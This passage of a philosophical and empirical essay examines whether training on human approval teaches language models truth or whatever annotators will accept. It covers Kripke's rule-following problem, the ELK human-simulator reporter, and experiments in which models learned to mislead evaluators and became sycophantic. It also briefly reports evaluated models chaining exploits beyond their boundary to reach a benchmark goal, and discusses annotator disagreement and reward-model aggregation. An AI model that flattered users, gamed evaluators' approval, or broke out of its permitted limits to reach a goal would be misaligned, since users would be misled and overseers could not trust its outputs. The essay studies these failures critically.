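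However, his own objection applies to him too. He limits his analysis to current systems, but he calls the lack of responsibility a conceptual matter that better training will not overcome. His account of error also shares a weakness of the agreement view. He describes misrepresentation as the defeat of a speaker's entitlement to a claim rather than as a failure to correspond to the world, so it's unclear how a false claim that nobody challenges could be an error. He requires the practice to respond to instruments and to success in action, but those depend on how things are.

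### Whether the lack of standing is a finding or a definition

Fenoglio's claim that no behaviour could give a model standing still has content, because standing can be checked in other ways. The record of appointments will show whether the clerk is a judge, even though her drafts won't. Similarly, we can check a model's standing by looking at how institutions treat it. If courts don't hear models as parties and nobody holds them to their word, that is a finding about present practice, which could change.

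He holds that conventions that emerge among models dealing only with each other are not norms until people take them up, and that an exchange no person ever reads has no standing, whatever it causes. Here he is deciding that only uptake by people counts, rather than describing how institutions work. Kripke's argument doesn't support this, because it requires a community that corrects its members but leaves open who can belong to one. If his reason is that only people can take part in a practice, he has assumed what he set out to show.

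The definition may still be useful for assigning blame, although that would not help us determine which answers are true. In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed a security incident in which models under evaluation had chained together unforeseen exploits to reach a benchmark goal. Fenoglio points out that people had set the goal, the permissions and the boundary, and had to answer for the breach. Blaming the models could have excused those people.

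### What a calculator gets wrong

A calculator with a damaged circuit shows 54 for 7 × 8. It hasn't asserted anything and nobody holds it responsible, but the display is wrong. People decided what the digits stand for and what the multiplication key is for. Given those decisions, the answer is 56 whatever anyone thinks. 54 would still be wrong if the owner copied it into her accounts and relied on it.

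Fenoglio's first condition is about who *enforces* correctness, but enforcing a standard differs from meeting it. A driver can break the speed limit on an empty road, where no one is there to enforce it. Fenoglio accepts something close to this when he allows that human communities can settle on errors. If they can, their acceptance can't be what makes an answer correct. He also accepts that a model's output can be wrong without being the model's mistake.

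He goes too far in denying that a hallucination is a failure inside the machine. The calculator's damaged circuit is such a failure, although the calculator isn't to blame. A model's internal states could fail in the same way if training gave them the function of carrying information about the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue. That kind of function doesn't require a place in a practice; a heart, for example, can malfunction even though it isn't accountable to anyone.

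Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could look for such a failure. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. Researchers can use a simple classifier to detect, from the model's internal activity, whether it encoded the subject as singular or plural. If the model encoded it as plural, and changing only that state corrects the verb, they have evidence that an internal error caused the wrong output. They still need a theory of what the state is for before they can call it an error, but a developer who finds such an error can repair the model as well as warn its users.

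In the brain example, "about 10 percent" is wrong even if only people hold the standard. If the seven annotators who preferred it wanted accuracy, they held the right standard but applied it badly, and training passed their mistake on to users who had no part in the vote.

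## Whether training on approval teaches truth or what annotators accept

A developer who trains a model on people's choices may want it to learn to say what is true, but the same training could teach it to say what annotators will believe is true. Both rules give the same answer and earn the same reward when annotators are right, so feedback favours one over the other only when annotators are wrong, and then it favours saying what they will believe.

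### Two rules and one reward

Here are three cases, with the short names "truth rule" and "approval rule".

| Question | What annotators think | Answer under the truth rule | Answer under the approval rule | Rule that feedback favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra, which is right | Canberra | Canberra | Neither |
| What share of the brain do people use? | About 10 percent, which is wrong | Virtually all | About 10 percent | Approval rule |
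| In which year did an obscure battle take place? | They don't know, and trust whichever answer sounds surer | The likeliest year, with a warning that the records conflict | A year, stated with confidence | Approval rule |

Suppose approval earns 1 and disapproval earns 0, and annotators have a false belief about a share $e$ of the questions. A model that follows the approval rule perfectly earns 1 per question, and a model that follows the truth rule earns $1-e$ on average. The approval rule's advantage is

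$$1 - (1 - e) = e$$

If annotators are wrong about 50 of 1,000 questions, a model that always gives the answer they accept will have all 1,000 answers approved, while a model that always gives the true answer will have 950 approved. Better annotators would narrow the gap and perfect ones would close it, but the truthful model could never get more approvals than the other.

This calculation assumes that the model can predict people's mistakes. A model that cannot predict which myths annotators believe will do about as well by aiming at the truth, so the advantage of the approval rule should grow as models get better at predicting people. The calculation also compares only the scores of the two rules and doesn't show which one training would produce. Training gradually strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded answers, so a model that begins by answering truthfully may mostly continue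 to do so. It could also end up with a mix of computations that matches neither rule.

Hofweber and colleagues concede that feedback may connect a model only to what annotators believe. The approval rule is one way that could happen.

### Kripke's argument and the limits of examples

In Kripke's example, the answers of someone who has only added numbers below 57 fit both addition and a rival rule, "quaddition". Any finite set of examples fits many rules. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply this to language models, treating the training data as the finite set of examples. They found that models trained on addition were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths seen in training but failed badly on longer ones. The method of addition is the same at any length, so the models had learned something else that fit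 the examples.

A developer can test for the crude form of the approval rule by asking a model about well-known myths. A model that answers "virtually all" to the brain question is not just repeating what most people believe. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains how Kripke's sceptic can reply to this kind of test. If someone says that she means addition by "plus" because she is disposed to give the sum whenever asked, the sceptic redefines quaddition so that it agrees with addition for all numbers small enough for her to add and differs only for larger ones. A similar variant of the approval rule is to say what is true on questions that someone can check and what people find convincing on the rest. No check could expose a model that followed this rule, because it would give false answers only where nobody could check.

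Kripke's problem differs somewhat from the developer's. His sceptic grants us every fact about a person's mind and behaviour, then asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant addition. The developer knows what she wants the model to do, but her data don't convey it. Even if there is a fact about which rule the model computes, the rewards would not reveal it. Kripke's argument still gives her a reason to doubt that more examples of the same kind will help.

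Kripke's own solution appeals to a community. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we can judge that someone means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with ours. Wright (1984) points out that on Kripke's reading this counts against a private speaker but not against a whole community. If so, perhaps the annotators' agreement could settle which rule a model should follow.

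Training on a community's approval would teach a model the approval rule rather than the truth rule, because the record of what the community approved always fits the first but fits the second only where the community was right. The solution that appeals to community agreement is also about what speakers mean, and agreement on meaning doesn't make their claims true.

Barman and colleagues raise two more difficulties. First, an ongoing practice of correction holds a human speaker to a rule, whereas a model is tested against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. Similarly, a reward model fitted to last year's votes keeps giving the same scores, even though annotators may have learned better since. Second, even if a practice settles which answers count as correct, it doesn't settle what ability produces a model's answers, so the developer still wouldn't know what her model had learned.

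### The diamond and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an alternative to truth that isn't strange. A developer therefore can't dismiss it in the way they might hope to dismiss strange alternatives, by expecting training to pass over them just as we expect a child not to learn quaddition.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor works out what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still look fine, so people would approve the plan.

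To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. So Christiano and his co-authors ask how to train a "reporter", an added part that answers questions about what the predictor has inferred, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple scenarios where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it still answers honestly in complicated ones.

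Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's internal model of the room into terms people use. The "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. If people make no mistakes in the simple scenarios, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If people make even one mistake there, the human simulator has lower loss because it copies the mistake. When a clever plan has replaced the diamond with a good fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

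The human simulator is another form of the approval rule, and the example gives a reason to expect it. People produced the training answers by watching videos and drawing conclusions, so a reporter that imitates this process is, in a sense, producing the answers in the correct way. Christiano and colleagues also give a reason for optimism, which is that the predictor already has the information, and translating it may be the most natural way to answer. They don't rely on this, because they want a method that works even in the worst case.

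Some later proposals tried to reward features that only an honest reporter would have. A human simulator's answers depend on little besides what people can see, so one idea was to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations consistent with the video. Its answers would vary a great deal with the state without revealing where the diamond was.

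All this is a thought experiment about what could happen. Experiments are needed to measure how often annotators reward falsehoods and how much models learn from it.

### Early evidence on annotators' mistakes

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied how annotators come to miss factual errors. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts, mostly written by models, for overall quality, and another group marked specific errors in the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and much more than factual errors did.

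Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously, and compared crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful marking of a subset. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Excluding refusals, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones by the researchers' count, but more by the crowdworkers' count. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, though the researchers note that they can't tell which causes the other. They offer only preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models more assertive, and they acknowledge that their own marking was not strictly unbiased.

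Newer models still write more forcefully than their evidence supports. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by four recent models with 150 by people and found that rhetorical emphasis exceeded signs of evidence by a wider margin in the models' essays. The comparison doesn't test whether human feedback causes this difference.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. When the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, with the largest fall in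 Llama 2.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human preferences contribute to sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model predicted annotators' choices from those labels. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but annotators also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

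"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also used 266 misconceptions to compare persuasive answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favored the endorsement 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the imagined users who held the misconceptions, so flattery can't explain their choices, and the false answers sometimes persuaded them.

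Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model, while using that model to pick the highest-scoring of several answers reduced others. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues think earlier training also contributed.

### What happened to evaluators after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, came closest to testing whether training teaches the approval rule. They chose two tasks with independent answer keys. In one, a model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a program, which was checked against an average of 34 tests.

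The researchers trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on rewards that imitated human judgement. They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge answers the models gave before and after training. Readers had three minutes for each answer and programmers had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
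|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward fitted to judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, reward fitted to general chatbot votes | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct than before, so almost none of the extra approval reflected better answers. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the model failed don't distort it. Evaluators also put in no less effort. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

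The trained models had learned to argue consistently for a wrong option and to invent or select supporting evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the official tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 percent of the official tests, although it failed the evaluator's first test.

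Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the answer key. These models became more correct, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers also grew far less. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading answers.

The experiment was limited by its small models, the little time evaluators had, and a programming reward based on two easy tests rather than people's votes. The team chose that reward because evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, and its results matched their verdicts almost as well as their verdicts matched one another. "Mislead" is also a strong word, since the results could occur without any intention to deceive.

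Some evidence, however, suggests that human-feedback training makes models more truthful. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) had models play a guide who helps tourists choose mushrooms. The guide knows what each colour and pattern is worth, and can say things that are true but useless or false but helpful. Human-feedback training made the guide more truthful and more helpful for both models that the team could compare before and after.

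The two experiments don't conflict. The mushroom values were in the prompt, so the model only had to report them accurately, which annotators can often recognise and reward. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, used questions that evaluators often got wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

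OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' reactions and released it. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

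OpenAI made several changes at once rather than running a controlled experiment, and it called its account of the causes an early assessment. Still, laboratory studies had predicted this kind of failure, and OpenAI's checks didn't catch it. Two of those checks, the user trial and the ratings, measured approval, so a model that had become better at winning approval would do well on both.

### Newer evidence on where sycophancy comes from

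*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' liking for agreement does not fully explain why models learn to be sycophantic. The team at Meta counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim didn't deserve it, since a model should agree with people who are right.

In three datasets of human preferences, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the pair than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement occurred where agreement was appropriate. The datasets differed most on claims that called for correction. When users made invalid claims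 about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons, yet a model trained on it can still learn that agreement in general earns reward. Whenever the user is right, "agree with users who are right" and "agree with users" call for the same answer, so real preference data has the same ambiguity as the first row of the table of cases.

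Sycophancy also has sources other than human preferences. When the team put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points across 14 models, with no further training. The team also cites a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### What reduces the harm

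Some remedies change the training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting preferences from more representative annotators and reweighting the examples so that pressure to agree isn't concentrated in the cases where users need correcting. They haven't yet tested whether a model trained this way is less sycophantic.

Another remedy is to prompt the reward model to favor truthful answers. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation it scored with a request for truthful answers and the assistant's agreement to give them. The reward model then selected less sycophantic answers, without any new votes from annotators. So it had already learned something about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

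A judge that always preferred truthful answers would do much better than an ordinary reward model. In one test, a model instructed to be sycophantic generated 4,096 answers to each misconception, and a judge picked the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75 percent of the time. The truthful judge still did so about 25 percent of the time, presumably because some sets of answers contained no correction. But to build such a judge, someone has to know which answers are true.

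Detecting the problem inside the model has proved difficult. Wen and colleagues tried a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance at identifying faulty programs from a model that had become misleading through ordinary feedback training. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

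### Three explanations of the same error

The researchers in these experiments judged some approved answers wrong, so they needed a standard other than their participants' approval. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used answers that several people had chosen without a time limit. Hosking and colleagues used their own careful marking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an automated grader, which they checked against human verdicts. A defender of the agreement view can therefore say that the studies show only that some people disagree with others.

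On the strict agreement view, "what is true" and "what annotators accept" are the same thing, so there is no question of which rule a model learns. This implies that the models in Wen's experiment really did improve, by 6 to 14 points, and that the evaluators who accepted their faulty programs made no mistake. The evaluators could hardly have agreed, since they were earning bonuses for getting the answer right.

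A more plausible version holds that approval counts only if annotators would keep it. An evaluator who accepted a program after it passed her three tests would withdraw her approval if she saw it fail a fourth. The GPT-4o case also seems to fit, because OpenAI withdrew its own approval within days. However, people also withdraw approval for bad reasons, as when someone abandons a true answer after reading a persuasive defence of a misconception. If every withdrawal counted, the true answer would then become incorrect. Only withdrawals that follow better evidence or more careful thought can count, which makes this version the same as the long-run view.

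A defender of the agreement view can avoid this by pointing out that communities give some judgements more authority than others. Programmers, for example, already agree that a full set of tests outweighs a ten-minute inspection. This existing agreement explains the errors in Wen's experiment without appealing to ideal inquiry. The explanation fails, however, when the authority is mistaken. If a program passes all 34 tests and then crashes for a customer, programmers will say that it was faulty all along and that the tests missed the fault. The defender can reply that programmers also agree that a crash outweighs the tests. But under that agreement, the program's behaviour determines whether it is correct, which is the factual view's own standard.

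The long-run view explains most of these errors well. Three minutes is too short to judge an argument about a long passage, and readers without a time limit are closer to the conditions in which people would settle on the right option. The vault is harder for this view to explain. If anyone can go in and examine the stone, better inquiry will expose the fake. But suppose the vault later burns down, and the only remaining trace of the theft is in the predictor's internal state. Unless inquirers can learn to read that state, they can no more discover the theft than the number of brontosauruses. Yet the human simulator's report that the diamond was there still seems plainly false.

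On the factual view, the report is false because the diamond was gone, and the program is faulty because it crashes on some inputs. This also explains how an answer key can contain mistakes. But it doesn't tell the developer how to train a model, since she still has to reward answers using somebody's judgement or some test. If she replaces her ten annotators with ten neurologists, the rule "say what neurologists accept" will earn at least as much reward as the rule "say what is true." The view does give her a reason to hold out of training some questions whose answers she has established in another way, such as by running the program. If she trained on them, good results on them would fit either rule.

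## Whose judgement counts when annotators disagree

Splits like the seven-to-three vote on the brain question are common in training data. A developer who turns them into one score per answer decides, often without meaning to, whose judgement shapes the model. Whether the result is reasonable depends on why the annotators disagreed. An annotator who believes a myth needs better information, but two psychiatrists who weigh the same risk differently may both have done their job well.

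### How often annotators agree

In 2022, InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. Recent figures for experts are similar. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by models. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs.

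Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate we would expect if each person gave out labels independently, at their usual frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. A version for several raters came to 0.428 for these experts. It was highest for reports on law (0.503) and science (0.476), and lowest for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). *FrankenReport* (2026) gives 0.43 on a related measure for people's ratings of report drafts.

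Kappa can mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a model should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators agreed 97.75 percent of the time on one question. Each annotator gave the same answer for almost every item, so chance alone would have produced 97.77 percent agreement, and kappa was slightly negative. Agreement also depends heavily on what people judge. Annotators agreed 99.25 percent of the time on whether a user's stated preference applied to a situation, but only 62 percent of the time on exactly which replies were acceptable.

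The choice of answers also matters. Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious factual errors and kept the two best for each question, so the experts had to choose between reports of similar quality. The 73 percent in 2022 and 71 percent in 2026 therefore don't form a trend.

People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer in 68 percent of them. The rate was 73.9 percent where the first preference was strong and 58.6 percent where it was slight. Some differences between annotators are much more stable. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of antithesis in recent research papers annoyed them. One marked 75 of 652 and the other marked 54, but only 13 were the same. When they saw the same sentences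 again, each annotator agreed with their own earlier judgements far more than with the other's.

### Mistakes and ambiguous questions

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish annotation errors from "human label variation", Barbara Plank's term for legitimate disagreement. Their examples of error are carelessness, misread instructions and interface faults. They cite Zhang and colleagues' analysis of two preference datasets, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30 percent of examples. Pure error accounted for less than a quarter of those disagreements.

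None of those examples describes the seven annotators who chose "about 10 percent", because their mistake was about brains. So a dataset can have few annotation errors and still contain many false answers.

An ambiguous question can divide annotators who agree on the facts. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence. The right year is 1957 if the question concerns the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 if it concerns Malaysia, which was formed that year from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A model can satisfy both groups of annotators by giving both dates and explaining them.

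The instructions can be ambiguous too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Asking them again would not expose the problem, because each could apply their own reading consistently.

### Values and professional frameworks

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes with a shared rubric, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. The team measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers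 rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor.

The lowest figure was for boundaries, which concerns how clearly an answer conveys a language model's limits. A strict psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A more lenient colleague gave 170 answers a 4, and the strict psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said a high score required the model to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

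In general, the lenient psychiatrist looked first for anything that could hurt someone, the strict one stressed the user's culture and circumstances, and the third cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. They disagreed most on answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least on answers about ADHD.

If one psychiatrist rates an answer 4 and another rates it 2, the average is 3, a score neither thinks the answer deserves. Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it would still depend on how many the developer hired who rate like the first and how many who rate like the second.

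Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that better calibration would not remove it. The interviews support this, but an unclear rubric also contributed to the dispute over boundaries. Both psychiatrists could see whether an answer contained the reminder, and the rubric could have specified whether to require it. They would still have disagreed about whether it should be required, which is a dispute about values. No one could observe some of the other relevant facts, such as whether an answer would lead a particular person to get help. "There's no blood test for a good response," one psychiatrist remarked, but a response can have good or bad effects even if there is no test for them. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so the study can't measure how consistent each psychiatrist's own scores would have been.

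Ordinary annotators also apply different thresholds. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a public dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of about 20,000 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed about nearly half of the posts. In the test set, they disagreed about 950 posts, and for 405 of these (42.6 percent) they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

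Crowdworkers had also highlighted the words that led them to a label. When two of them labelled one of these borderline posts differently, the words they had both highlighted usually made up more than half of the words either had highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Careless reading doesn't explain this well, so the crowdworkers probably had different thresholds for what counts as hatred. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out noise with only three labels per post.

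Annotators also have to weigh one value against another. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair from two safety datasets better fit each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs, where the annotator's choice determined which principle took priority. Even when the principles did not conflict, annotators chose the answer that fit them less well 28.9 percent of the time in one dataset and 14 to 20 percent in the other. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. That seems too harsh, since the researchers picked the principles after the annotators had chosen, and GPT-4o may have misapplied them.

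### Preferences made up on the spot

Some people answer questions they had no view on before being asked. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, many of their answers were close to random.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether individual annotators were consistent in two datasets where content was scored from 0 to 100. When the same annotator scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of cases in one dataset and 36 percent in the other. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

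The team then examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same content differed by at least 15 points. It judged that 25 of them reflected no real preference, and that 14 reflected a preference the person had formed from whatever seemed important at that moment. These proportions apply only to cases the team had selected for inconsistency.

Inconsistent annotators also shifted the results in one direction. In the dataset about harm, the more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher, and leaving out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. Consistency is evidence that a person has a view, but the view may be wrong. Someone who has believed the 10 percent figure for years will choose it every time. People who score almost everything near 100 also have little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether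 filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

### What a pooled score leaves out

Suppose 60 percent of annotators always prefer answer A and 40 percent always prefer answer B. The fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. If instead every annotator is undecided and picks A 60 percent of the time, the gap is the same, so training has the same effect. With $\beta$ at 0.2 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model will give A about 88 percent of the time in either case.

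When annotators split 60–40 between two answers, they may all be undecided, each choosing the more popular answer 60 percent of the time, or they may be divided into two groups that always choose differently. Nobody loses much if they are all undecided, but if they are divided, the model usually gives four people in ten an answer they would never choose. A developer can't distinguish the two cases by comparing annotators with each other, because two randomly chosen annotators agree 52 percent of the time in both. She has to record who chose which answer and ask the same people again. Annotators in a divided group will repeat their choice every time, while undecided annotators will do so only 52 percent of the time.

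Pooling can also make a model overconfident. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier on the majority label for each HateXplain post. It matched the majority on 80 percent of undisputed posts and 58 percent of disputed ones. That drop is hard to interpret, because a two-to-one vote could easily have gone the other way with three different crowdworkers. The classifier's confidence is more informative. It averaged 71 percent on disputed posts where the classifier missed the majority label. A classifier that modelled each crowdworker separately before averaging was slightly less accurate on disputed posts, but its confidence averaged only about 50 percent when it missed the majority label on them.

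Making annotators choose a single answer hides how many answers they would accept. Chua and colleagues let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three answers to prompts about topics such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged each of 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79 percent), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants. On a prompt about the use of Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business custom. A method that keeps only the top answer would discard the second.

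The 79 percent figure is weak evidence of a hidden consensus. Participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers, and if they had accepted that many at random, about 80 percent of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The instructions also told them that there was no single correct answer. The format is still useful because it lets annotators mark two answers as acceptable, whereas a forced choice makes them pick one.

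### Reward models and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when something it can't see affects people's choices. They call this "hidden context", and it might be who the annotator is or which instructions she had. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of an answer $a$ is its average success against the possible answers:

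$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$. With two answers, the rule is a majority vote, but with three it can go against the majority. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average against the others |
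|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, even though most annotators prefer A to either alternative. If the developer had never sampled C, A would have scored highest. So the choice of which answers to compare can change the winner even when every annotator's preferences stay the same. B may be a sensible compromise here, because nobody ranks it last, while 40 percent of annotators rank A last.

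The rule also rewards insincere voting. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 percent and A would win.

Comparisons don't record how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users are from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US government aid for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80 percent of the total and each loses 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 percent gain 10 units each. Users gain 1.2 units on average from the mention, but answers that include it lose 80 percent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score those answers lower.

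Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using comparisons alone can always recover the average benefit. The standard method does rank answers by average benefit if the hidden influences act like the same kind of random noise on every answer. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because income affects how people value one particular piece of information. The team also notes that giving strong preferences more weight could let a small group with extreme demands decide the outcome.

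They also built a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range signals a possible conflict. They tested it on data that mixed choices made for helpfulness with choices made for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 percent of the time. A cautious version of the new model, which scored each answer by the low end of its range, did so 13 percent of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only 2 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

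### When a majority is evidence of the truth

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave a reason in 1785 for trusting majorities on questions that have a right answer. Suppose an odd number $n$ of judges choose between two answers, each judge is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

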